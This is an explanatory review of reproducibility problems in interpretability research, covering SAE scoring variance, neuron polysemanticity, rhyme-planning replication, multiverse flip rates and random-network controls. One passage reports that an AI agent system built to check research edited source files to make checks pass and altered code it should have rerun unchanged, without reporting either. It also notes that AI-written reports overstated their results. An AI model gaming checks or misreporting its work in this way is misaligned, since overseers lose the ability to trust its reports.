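| Pythia-160M | Detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia-160M | Fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M | Purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus-8B | Simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus-8B | Detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
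| Apertus-8B | Fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus-8B | Purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The paper's text gives somewhat different values for a few of these shares, but architecture's share is small in both versions. The choice of scoring text alone accounted for more variation than architecture in all eight rows. Researchers who score two SAEs on different text or different samples therefore can't tell whether a gap in scores comes from the SAEs.

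The result depends on the range of options tested. Moving from web pages to source code is a big change, while the three architectures may be about equally interpretable. Including a much better SAE would have increased the share in the last column. The study also used a single scorer model and one layer per model, so it can't show how much those choices matter.

### Stable averages and unstable rankings

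The average score over many features can stay the same while the ranking of individual features changes. In Pythia-160M, the average detection score was between 0.61 and 0.63 for all five samples of passages. But the ten highest-scoring features on one sample were no more likely than randomly chosen features to be in the top ten on another. With about 240 features, two random sets of ten would share fewer than one feature on average. Anyone who uses these scores to choose features for steering or closer study could therefore get an almost entirely different set from a new sample of passages.

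One reason is that the scores are coarse. Detection uses yes-or-no answers about 10 passages that activate the feature and 10 that don't, so a score can change only in steps of 0.05. The standard deviation across Pythia's features was 0.05 to 0.06, about one step, so the scores are of little use for ranking the features.

Van der Ben and colleagues also report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features. They treat values below 0.5 as poor. When only the sampled passages changed, it was 0.178 for detection in Pythia and 0.071 in Apertus. Averaging over several samples would help. If r is the correlation for one sample, the reliability of an average over n samples is

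n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Reaching 0.75 would take 14 samples in Pythia and 40 in Apertus. The estimates for simulation and purity were slightly below zero, so averaging might not help, however many samples were used.

Averages were not always stable either. Pythia's average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 over the five samples. With 240 features, chance differences between passages should move the average by only about 0.02, so something must have shifted most of the scores together. The paper doesn't identify a cause. It defines simulation as predicting activations token by token, but the prompt it prints calls for one number per text. If the experiment used that prompt as written, each correlation is computed from only a few numbers and is much noisier.

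Checking that the descriptions agree would not reveal these problems. For one feature, all five samples led to nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Rewording a description usually had little effect on its scores. In Apertus, the top ten features by simulation or detection score stayed almost the same across paraphrases. Fuzzing scores were less stable, with intraclass correlations across paraphrases below 0.3 in both models. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, so the other metrics may look more stable than they would with a different scorer.

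### When differences between texts are real

Some of the variation between texts is not error. A feature that responds to Python functions may be easy to describe from GitHub code and hard to describe from Wikipedia, where it is rarely active. Both scores could be accurate for their own text, whereas a change in the random sample should ideally make no difference.

Van der Ben and colleagues reply that rankings also changed between the Pile and C4, which they regard as similar web text. The overlap between the two top-ten lists was below chance in both models. This is good evidence of noise, but the Pile also contains code, scientific papers and court opinions, so some of the difference could be real. Repeating the comparison with two separate samples of C4 would remove that doubt.

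The choice of text also determines which features receive a score. Of Pythia's sampled features, 258 were active at least once in the Pile and 215 in Wikipedia. Requiring each feature to be active in ten passages would have cut the number of usable features in Apertus by about half. Two papers can therefore report average scores over different features of the same SAE.

### Counting a neuron once or twice

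Researchers turned to SAEs largely because a model's neurons, the units inside each MLP, seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that this view of neurons was too pessimistic. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

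A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. If a neuron with output vector w has an activation of 3, the MLP adds 3w to the residual stream, and if the activation is −3, the MLP subtracts 3w. Cammarata counts the two poles separately, so a neuron whose activation is positive for baseball and negative for contract law has two poles with one function each, rather than two unrelated functions in a single unit.

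The 90% figure is for poles, so it doesn't determine what share of whole neurons have one main job. That share could be close to zero if the two poles of every neuron had unrelated jobs. It could be about 90% if a neuron's poles usually had related jobs, or if most neurons rarely activated strongly on one side. To find out, researchers would have to label both poles of the same neurons and compare the labels.

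Splitting neurons by sign makes sense because positive and negative activations push the residual stream in opposite directions, so later layers can respond to them differently. SAE features are also never negative, so comparing them with one side of a neuron is fairer than comparing them with the whole neuron. Splitting would change little in GPT-2, where a neuron's activation can't go below about −0.17, but many newer models multiply two numbers to get each activation, and the result can be strongly positive or strongly negative. However, splitting doubles the number of units to explain, and "90% of neurons have one job" is a stronger claim than the audits support.

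Cammarata notes that the figure also depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes and on what counts as one job. For strong activations in some small samples, the share of poles without arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97%. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, also considers the two extremes separately. It finds that neurons in one Qwen model have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and it acknowledges that some neurons do have unrelated jobs.

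Judging a neuron by its output instead of its inputs can change the count again. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a Llama neuron that promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two functions if judged by its inputs but only one if judged by its output. It promotes "John" only when its activation is negative, so someone who inspected only positive activations would miss this. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That figure is a share of cases rather than neurons, so it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's.

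Critics have so far mostly questioned other parts of the argument. Tigges and colleagues had found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised their model's loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 models. The results show that a larger model can look cleaner by percentage even when it leaves far more neurons to explain. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

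Part of the original result also came from which neurons Tigges and colleagues counted. Their mixture-of-experts model uses one of its MLPs, the shared expert, on every token. They left the shared expert untouched and kept 7.8% of the neurons in the other MLPs. inneratom-ai reports that about 18% of the neurons are kept if the shared expert is included, or 12% if all the neurons are also ranked together.

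In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but argues that how hard a network is to interpret depends on the dataset. No one has yet independently tested the 90% estimate, but inneratom-ai announced a labeling study to do so in late November 2026.

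## Reproducing a finding when settings are missing

Papers rarely report every choice described so far, so anyone who wants to check a finding first has to work out what the researchers did. A sensible order is:

1. Rerun the released code unchanged, with the same library versions if possible, and keep that run as a reference.
2. Go through the computation from loading the model to averaging the metric, and list every setting the paper leaves open.
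3. Look for each setting in the code, then in figures and captions, then ask the authors. Mark the remaining settings as guesses and try several values for each.
4. Match an intermediate number before the headline result, such as the token IDs, the length of the activations, an SAE's reconstruction error or the unmodified model's accuracy. A mismatch in the headline number could come from any step.
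5. Split the claim into parts and say which of them the new results support.

### Anthropic's rhyme-planning result

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers studied the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features reconstruct the outputs of MLPs in several layers. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the final word, but only at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for another word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

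Outsiders can't rerun this experiment because the model and transcoder are private. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) instead tried to replicate it on open models.

| Setting | Original | Jacopin's attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters |
| Transcoder | Private, 30 million features | Six open ones, with at most 2.5 million features |
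| Method of finding features | Trace back from a particular completion | Search for features whose output directions match rhyming words |
| Steering strength | Not reported | Eight values from 0.5 to 100 |
| Probability without steering | Not reported | Measured each time |
| End of the prompt | The line break | Just before the rhyme word, and in later tests the line break |

Jacopin split the claim into three parts: steering works at only one position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are already active there. The first part does not by itself show planning, because steering just before the rhyme word would also change the rhyme in a model that doesn't plan ahead.

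In each of the seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, steering worked at only one position, which reproduces the shape of the original figure. But that position was the last token of the prompt, or in one case the token before it. Steering at the line breaks had no effect on the rhyme at any strength. Rhyme features were about as common at line breaks as elsewhere, or rarer.

The best value for the missing strength ranged from 1 to 25, which is unsurprising because a strength means little without the scale of the vector. The choice of feature mattered even more than the strength. In one Qwen model, adding a feature closer to the target word raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability. The baseline was about 3 in 10 million, so the word's probability still reached only 0.9%. Only two of the seven combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85, made the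 word likely enough to change what the model would write.

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore also ended prompts at the line break, steered there, and let the models write the whole line. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, 703 of 720 steered lines began with the added word, "around", while no unsteered lines did. A typical steered line was "Around the beach he soon found out."

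The number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 without steering to 38 with it, but some of these lines ended in "around". Without them, the counts are 17 and 23, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.42). A stricter recount, which excludes every line containing "around", gives 17 unsteered lines and 0 steered ones. This recount is too weak to support Jacopin's conclusion that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced on its own. Only 17 of the 720 steered lines lack "around", and at the unsteered rate, fewer than one of those would end in the new rhyme.

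The best evidence against the model planning its rhyme at the line break comes from a test that doesn't use a transcoder. Jacopin replaced the whole residual stream at the line break, in every layer, with activations from a poem that differed only in the last word of the previous line. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement (p = 0.12). The test uses no features or steering strength, so a poor choice of either can't explain the result. However, it covers only Gemma 2 2B, and it leaves the previous line's last word in place, so the model may get the rhyme from that word.

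### Errors that gave plausible numbers

Jacopin had described an earlier set of experiments, in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), as replicating the original figure. In that paper's code, three rhyme features were active at the final token, with strengths of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. But the code gave the transcoder's encoder the residual stream after the MLP, while its developers had trained it on the stream before the MLP. With the correct input, all three strengths were exactly 0.

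This error showed up in the transcoder's reconstruction of the MLP's output at layer 25. With the correct input, the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.945 to the actual output, but with the wrong input it was worse than predicting zero. The steering results couldn't reveal the error, because steering uses only the decoder's directions.

The correction also changes what "suppressing" a feature meant. Setting an active feature to a negative value removes its contribution and pushes the model in the opposite direction. If the feature is already at 0, the same operation only adds the push. In all seven combinations, the features Jacopin suppressed were inactive at the position where steering worked, so the experiment didn't test the original's suppression of an active plan.

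Other errors were just as easy to miss. A wrong assumption about the BOS token made the code measure the probability of "self" instead of "myself" in Qwen3 models. Printing the target token would have exposed this immediately. Software changes lowered one headline probability from 0.777 to 0.687, even though the weights were identical. In a comparison of two kinds of transcoder, one seemed to have almost no effect until Jacopin corrected the rule for ranking its features. It then raised the target's probability by about 0.9.

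### Different models may plan differently

Even a flawless replication could fail to reproduce the finding if the new model doesn't plan at the line break. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the open models.

Probing results suggest that model size matters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared probes at the line break with probes at the first token of the new line. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, the line-break probes' advantage was indistinguishable from zero for models with up to 8 billion parameters but clear for the largest model. In Gemma-3, the advantage rose from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. These results fit the idea that small models lack a plan at the line break, though probes alone can't confirm it.

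Models of similar size can also differ in how they handle rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night" and stays active at the line break after a couplet's first line. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the line break, and steering there doesn't control Llama's rhymes. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), larger Qwen3 models begin the second line with little planning, and their rhyme features take effect near the end of that line.

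Jacopin's result is weak evidence against the claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Jacopin presents it as a possible limit on where the claim applies. Using both methods on one model would help show whether the results differ because of the model or the search method. If Anthropic searched for features in Haiku the way Jacopin did and also found nothing at the line break, the search method would be the likely cause. Researchers outside Anthropic could run the test without a transcoder on larger open models.

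### Two explanations of the same networks

Researchers can also disagree about a network when the setup is the same and the code is public. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks with one hidden layer on group operations, such as combining two permutations of five items into one. Mathematicians can assign each permutation x a matrix ρ(x) so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks look up the matrices for the inputs a and b, multiply them, and score each possible answer c by

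tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. The correct answer gets the highest score. In their main network, scores of this form for two kinds of matrix explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the directions that carried the product of the larger matrices raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture and task but looked at each neuron's input before the activation function, and found that it took only a few distinct values. For example, part of a neuron's input might depend only on where the first permutation sends one particular item. The permutations that give the same value form a coset. The contributions from the two permutations cancel when the answer belongs to a certain coset, so an active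 neuron rules that coset out. Enough neurons together leave only one possible answer. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks.

Stander and colleagues argued that cosets explained most of the earlier evidence equally well. They found the matrix lookup and the matrix multiplication only in the simplest case, which tracks whether a permutation is even or odd.

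Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both patterns in every network they examined. In their account, each permutation x contributes to a neuron's input a term of the form

bᵀρ(x)a

where a and b are fixed vectors, and b belongs to a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For permutations of five items, the set can be five evenly spaced vectors. The term contains ρ(x), so an analysis that looks for these matrices will find them. But ρ(x) can move b to only five places, so the term takes only five values, as an analysis of cosets would expect.

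Chughtai and colleagues projected weights and activations onto the directions of the matrices, while Stander and colleagues plotted individual neurons, which explains what each team noticed. They reached contradictory conclusions mostly because each team found a real property and inferred a whole algorithm from it. Even the failure to find a matrix lookup seems to be partly a dispute about definitions, since Stander and colleagues also saw weights concentrated on the matrices' directions but attributed this to cosets. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use the case to argue for continuous review and say that differences in method made the two papers incomparable. That seems too strong, since Wu and colleagues could test for both properties in the same networks.

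Interventions hadn't settled the matter either. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. These networks can't use cosets in this way because 53 is prime, so there are no smaller subgroups to build them from. Every intervention still changed performance in the same direction as before. For example, replacing the activation function with an absolute value lowered the loss in both cases, an effect Stander and colleagues had cited as evidence for cosets. The interventions could have ruled out the coset explanation, but their results only weakly support it.

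Wu and colleagues then turned each explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy without trying every input. They did this for 100 networks trained on permutations of five items. With the coset explanation, the guaranteed minimum was 0% for every network. With their own explanation, it was at least 95% for 45 networks and 0% for about half. They caution that a low minimum doesn't refute an explanation, because translating the explanation into a program involves further choices. They say they understand only about half of the networks.

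### Checking research by running its code

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that checks interpretability research by running its code. They tested it on 30 projects. Ten were replications of known findings by AI agents, ten were open-ended studies by AI agents, and ten were human researchers' public repositories. One agent repeats the experiments from the plan and code without seeing the report, and another compares the results. The system checked each project three times, and a failure in any pass counted.

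More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that didn't match the results. One crash or one block of duplicated code was enough to count as a reproducibility failure, so the first figure doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were wrong. Human reviewers agreed with the system's judgments about duplicated code only 30–40% of the time.

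MechEvalAgent's overall agreement with human reviewers was above 80%, but it fell to about 45% when the system couldn't run code. The system caught 67 of the 87 problems the reviewers found, plus 51 they missed. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and only one checked each project, so these figures need independent confirmation.

Several reports by AI agents didn't match the code or results behind them:

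- One report gave a logit correlation of 0.66 for a circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72. The code had used only the first 20 examples, and the report didn't mention this.
- A report on the Mary-and-John task said its results "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference. On average, it slightly preferred the wrong name.
- One report presented a neuron's score of +0.13 as covering a whole multilingual task, but the score came from translation alone. A human reviewer noticed this and MechEvalAgent did not.

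The human repositories had gaps too. One lacked the code for the probes and adversarial attacks described in its paper, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open.

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited source files to make a check pass and occasionally altered code it was supposed to rerun exactly, without reporting these changes. Bai and colleagues restricted its file access and tracked any changes. Anyone who delegates a reproduction to an AI agent should do the same, since an unreported fix can hide the missing setting that the reproduction was meant to find.

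### What released code settles

Complete code with recorded software versions shows which layer, tokens, baseline, strength and metric the researchers used. With it, Jacopin would not have had to guess the steering strength, even without access to Claude.

A successful rerun doesn't show that the code is correct. For example, rerunning the original deception-probe code, which Cooney and colleagues later corrected, would only have repeated its threshold error. Having the code also doesn't settle what a result means, as the dispute over group operations shows. And the code rarely includes the settings that researchers tried and dropped, so a rerun can't show how many other reasonable analyses would have given a different answer.

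## Testing whether a finding survives other defensible settings

Researchers have to run other reasonable analyses to learn whether a finding survives them. Psychologists developed methods for this after discovering how easily unreported choices can produce a result.

*False-positive psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) describes the problem of undisclosed flexibility, where researchers can try several ways of collecting and analyzing data but report only one. A standard significance test should give a false positive 5% of the time. In the paper's simulations, four common practices, such as choosing which measurements to report, each raised this rate to between 7.7% and 12.6%. Using all four raised it to 61%.

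*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposes processing the raw data in every reasonable way, analyzing each version and reporting all the results. FORRT's glossary entry *Multiverse analysis* describes the specification curve as a similar method with a different display. The curve sorts the results from lowest to highest and marks which choices produced each one.

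Different researchers make different choices in practice. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions, as *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes. The teams reached different answers.

### From a grid to a flip rate

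A researcher testing an interpretability finding first lists the choices behind it and, for each choice, the options a competent colleague could defend, preferably with a published source for every option. This takes judgment because, as *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) points out, such choices are rarely grounded in strong theory. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) recommends asking outside experts. AI agents can also suggest options, but someone has to check their suggestions. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents proposed 1,857 options for reanalyzing published papers, and a validation step rated only 952 valid.

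The settings being compared should all be ways of answering the same question. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) requires specifications to have the same target, or at least comparable ones. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reports two kinds of regression separately because they estimate different quantities. In interpretability, zero and mean ablation can also measure different things, so pooling their results can make two correct results look like a disagreement.

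The next step, before seeing any results, is to choose a rule for turning each result into a claim. The rule can matter as much as the grid. For one paper in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, all 216 specifications gave an effect in the same direction, but the effect was also statistically significant in only 30% of them.

The researcher then runs every specification and counts how many give each claim. If n_c of N specifications give claim c, the flip rate is

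flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, give different claims. If ten specifications split 6, 3 and 1 among three claims, then 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs agree, so the flip rate is 1 − 36/90 = 0.6. The most common claim's share also happens to be 0.6, but a split of 6 and 4 has the same largest share and a flip rate of 0.53.

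The flip rate of a large grid can't go much above 50% when there are two possible claims, or much above 89% when there are nine. A rate of 45% is therefore close to the worst possible result for a yes-or-no claim.

A flip rate is not the probability that a finding is false, because the researcher did not draw the specifications at random from all possible analyses. It also depends on how many options the researcher lists on each side. Suppose the six agreeing specifications in the example each come in five nearly identical versions. The split becomes 30, 3 and 1, and the flip rate falls from 0.60 to 0.22, although the researcher has learned nothing new.

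### 15,840 ways to find one circuit

Mahale ran the largest test of this kind in interpretability, asking whether circuit explanations are stable enough to serve as the documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems. The test used GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. Mahale took each option from a published implementation and registered the analysis plan before the main run.

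The grid covered seven kinds of choice. Five of them defined the discovery runs: seven discovery objectives (ways of scoring connections), seven ablation methods, four ways of corrupting the prompts, two prompt wordings and five samples of prompts. Two of the ablation methods don't use corrupted prompts, so there were 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption, and 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 discovery runs. Combining each run with four metrics and three size thresholds gave 18,480 specifications. One discovery objective crashed every time, which left 15,840.

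Fixed code, rather than a language model, then turned each circuit into a claim about which layers it mostly used (early, middle or late) and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. Only 7,561 specifications produced a claim, because no circuit met the threshold in the others.

The flip rate was 73.2%, far above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in the early layers, had a share of 41.1%, and the next, a sparse circuit in the late layers, had 28.5%. These claims place the same task in different parts of the same model, so they contradict each other.

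Mahale then compared only specifications that shared a given choice, to see how much standardizing it would help.

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Corruption of the prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |

The 59.4% that remains when the metric is held fixed is arguably a fairer main figure than 73.2%, because two of the four metrics measure different things. Sufficiency measures how well the circuit works alone, and comprehensiveness measures how much the model loses without it. The 59.4% still pools ablation methods that may also measure different things.

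### How much of the disagreement is about size

The contradiction between early and late layers comes largely from comparing very large circuits with small ones. The threshold rule selected from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to the same claim. Judging by the counts, this must be the most common claim, so these circuits make up 87% of those that led to it. Random circuits that large also lead to only one claim, because they touch every component.

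To control for this, Mahale removed size from the claim, leaving only the layers, and compared circuits with the same number of connections. The flip rate fell to 27.1% (95% confidence interval 25.5% to 28.6%), which is still above the limit. The claim never flipped between circuits with at least 5,000 connections, which make up about 40% of the pairs. Without those pairs, the flip rate would be about 45%.

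Most of the remaining pairs are circuits with only 10 connections. The smallest circuits got the right answer on only about half of the prompts, so few researchers would publish them as explanations of the task. Many probably passed the threshold because they were scored on comprehensiveness, which can be high when removing a few connections does a lot of damage, even if those connections can't do the task alone. The threshold rule discarded 0.3% of specifications that used comprehensiveness but 63–78% of those that used the other metrics, so 52% of the claims were based on comprehensiveness instead of the intended 25%. A rule that also required the circuit to do the task well would be a fairer test of what researchers actually report.

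The discards change the headline figure less than one might expect. If "no circuit" were counted as a tenth outcome, the flip rate would be about 67%, and "no circuit" would be the most common outcome, at 52%.

The circuits were not arbitrary, since their flip rate was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits, when size was fixed and the size class was restored to the claim. Without controlling for size, they had flipped more often than random circuits (73.2% versus 67.7%).

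The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale registered a second grid, with 924 discovery runs on Pythia-160M, but had not run it when the paper came out in August 2026. The software lacks some defensible options, and adding them could lower the 73.2% flip rate as well as raise it, so the paper isn't justified in calling that figure a lower bound.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

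Two circuits can share few connections and still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task, in which the model has to predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". The researchers built the sequences from words in four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They extracted three circuits for each condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, or 75 circuits in total.

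Most of the difference that made the circuits look specialized came from repeating the extraction. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined connections (their Jaccard overlap), while two circuits from the same band shared only 39%.

Makou and colleagues then took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. The average improvement on the other conditions was 81–97% as large as on that band, whereas specialized connections should have helped mainly on that band. A core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

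To check that their tests could detect real specialization, they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules and confirmed by ablation that different components handled each rule. The same tests detected both structural and functional differences in these models.

However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the rarer-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits.

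On this view, Mahale's flip rate might only measure which of many equivalent circuits the software happened to find. Mahale replies that the circuits in the grid didn't succeed on the same prompts. They agreed on 60% of prompts, which is about what chance would give. For example, two circuits that are each right on a random 80% of prompts will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015 for Mahale's circuits, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

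This shows that the circuits don't behave identically, but it is weaker evidence that they use different mechanisms. Circuits that barely do the task will be right on different prompts mostly by chance. Among the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, kappa depends on whether they make the same few mistakes. Two circuits could contain the same mechanism and still make different mistakes because the rest of the model was ablated differently. Exchanging activations between the circuits, as Makou and colleagues did, would be a more direct test.

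Makou and colleagues mainly varied the words, whereas Mahale's grid included different ablation methods and metrics. For each model, Makou and colleagues chose a threshold that kept the circuits accurate. They also repeated the core analysis with two other discovery methods and with neighboring thresholds. The neighboring thresholds changed the circuits' size by a factor of two to three but had little effect on how well the added connections transferred. These results suggest that changing the words rarely changes the mechanism found, but they don't show whether circuits found with different ablation methods or metrics are also interchangeable.

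When two circuits reproduce a model's outputs equally well, a claim that the computation happens in one of them can be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the model perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. They are the same size, so preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help to choose between them. An intervention can show that the circuit with only B is incomplete. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but that circuit still predicts 0. Until someone runs that experiment, researchers can accurately claim only that either component is sufficient to reproduce the model's outputs.

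### Resampling the prompts

Even with fixed settings, a circuit can change with the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks. They reran the discovery method on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the original prompts, with some repeated and others left out.

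Circuits found on bootstrap resamples had an average pairwise overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The low bootstrap figure is surprising, because bootstrapping is meant to imitate drawing new data. Until someone explains the gap, it is safer to report the overlap for both bootstrap resamples and new datasets.

Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's effect exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was about half its mean. With a fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but discovery methods then use the averaged score to keep or drop each connection, so a tiny change in score can move a borderline connection in or out of the circuit.

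Changing the settings could replace almost the whole circuit. On a task about comparing years, two settings gave the instruction-tuned Llama model circuits of 28 and 10 connections. The circuits shared 3 of their 35 distinct connections, an overlap of 0.086, but were about equally good, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. This fits the idea that several circuits can do the same job. On the Mary-and-John task, the overlap was as low as 0.071, but those circuits had 12 connections or fewer and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about good circuits.

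Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Such a threshold would be hard to apply across circuits of different sizes, because a circuit with 10 connections that lies entirely inside one with 100 has an overlap of only 0.1.

Mahale's table is consistent with these results, even though fixing the sample of prompts barely changed the flip rate. Mahale was still varying everything else, and those differences were large enough to hide the effect of sampling.

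Claims about what a component does may survive better than claims about exactly where it is in the network. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compared nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models. Attention heads that attend to the previous token appeared consistently after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the network were considerably less consistent.

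### Running the pipeline on an untrained network

A result can be stable across every setting without reflecting anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software showed brain activity related to the people's emotions because the analysis did not correct for the many comparisons it made.

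The equivalent test in interpretability is to run the same pipeline on copies of the network with random weights. If B copies give scores and k of them match or beat the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 copies it is 0.0099.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to sentiment probes on BERT. Probes at every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of the model, although the later layers came closer. For probes that predict parts of speech, only those at the middle layers did significantly better than the randomized copies.

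The comparison with a random network measures how much the training added, so the other layers may still contain the information. Even a random network passes on which words it received, and words alone carry a lot of information about sentiment and grammar.

The choice of what to randomize therefore matters. In a test on Pythia-160M, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45. When these embeddings were kept and the later layers were randomized, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers did clearly better. Much of the location information the probes used was already in the embeddings, but the later layers added some.

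| Control | What it keeps | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The real activations | The probe found more than chance patterns |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the text | Training made a difference |
| Trained embeddings, random later layers | Information about individual words | The later layers added something |
| Random circuit of the same size | The number of connections | The choice of connections matters |
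| SAE with random directions | The trained model and its activations | Learning the directions made a difference |

SAE scores can fail such tests too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. As a check, they gave the trained model random noise in place of word embeddings, and scores fell almost to chance. In smaller models, the trained version scored higher than the randomized one.

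Heap and colleagues distinguished trained models from randomized ones with a different measure, which was how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, while in randomized models features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A feature that responds only to the word "Paris" is easy to describe, so it scores well even if the network has learned nothing about Paris.

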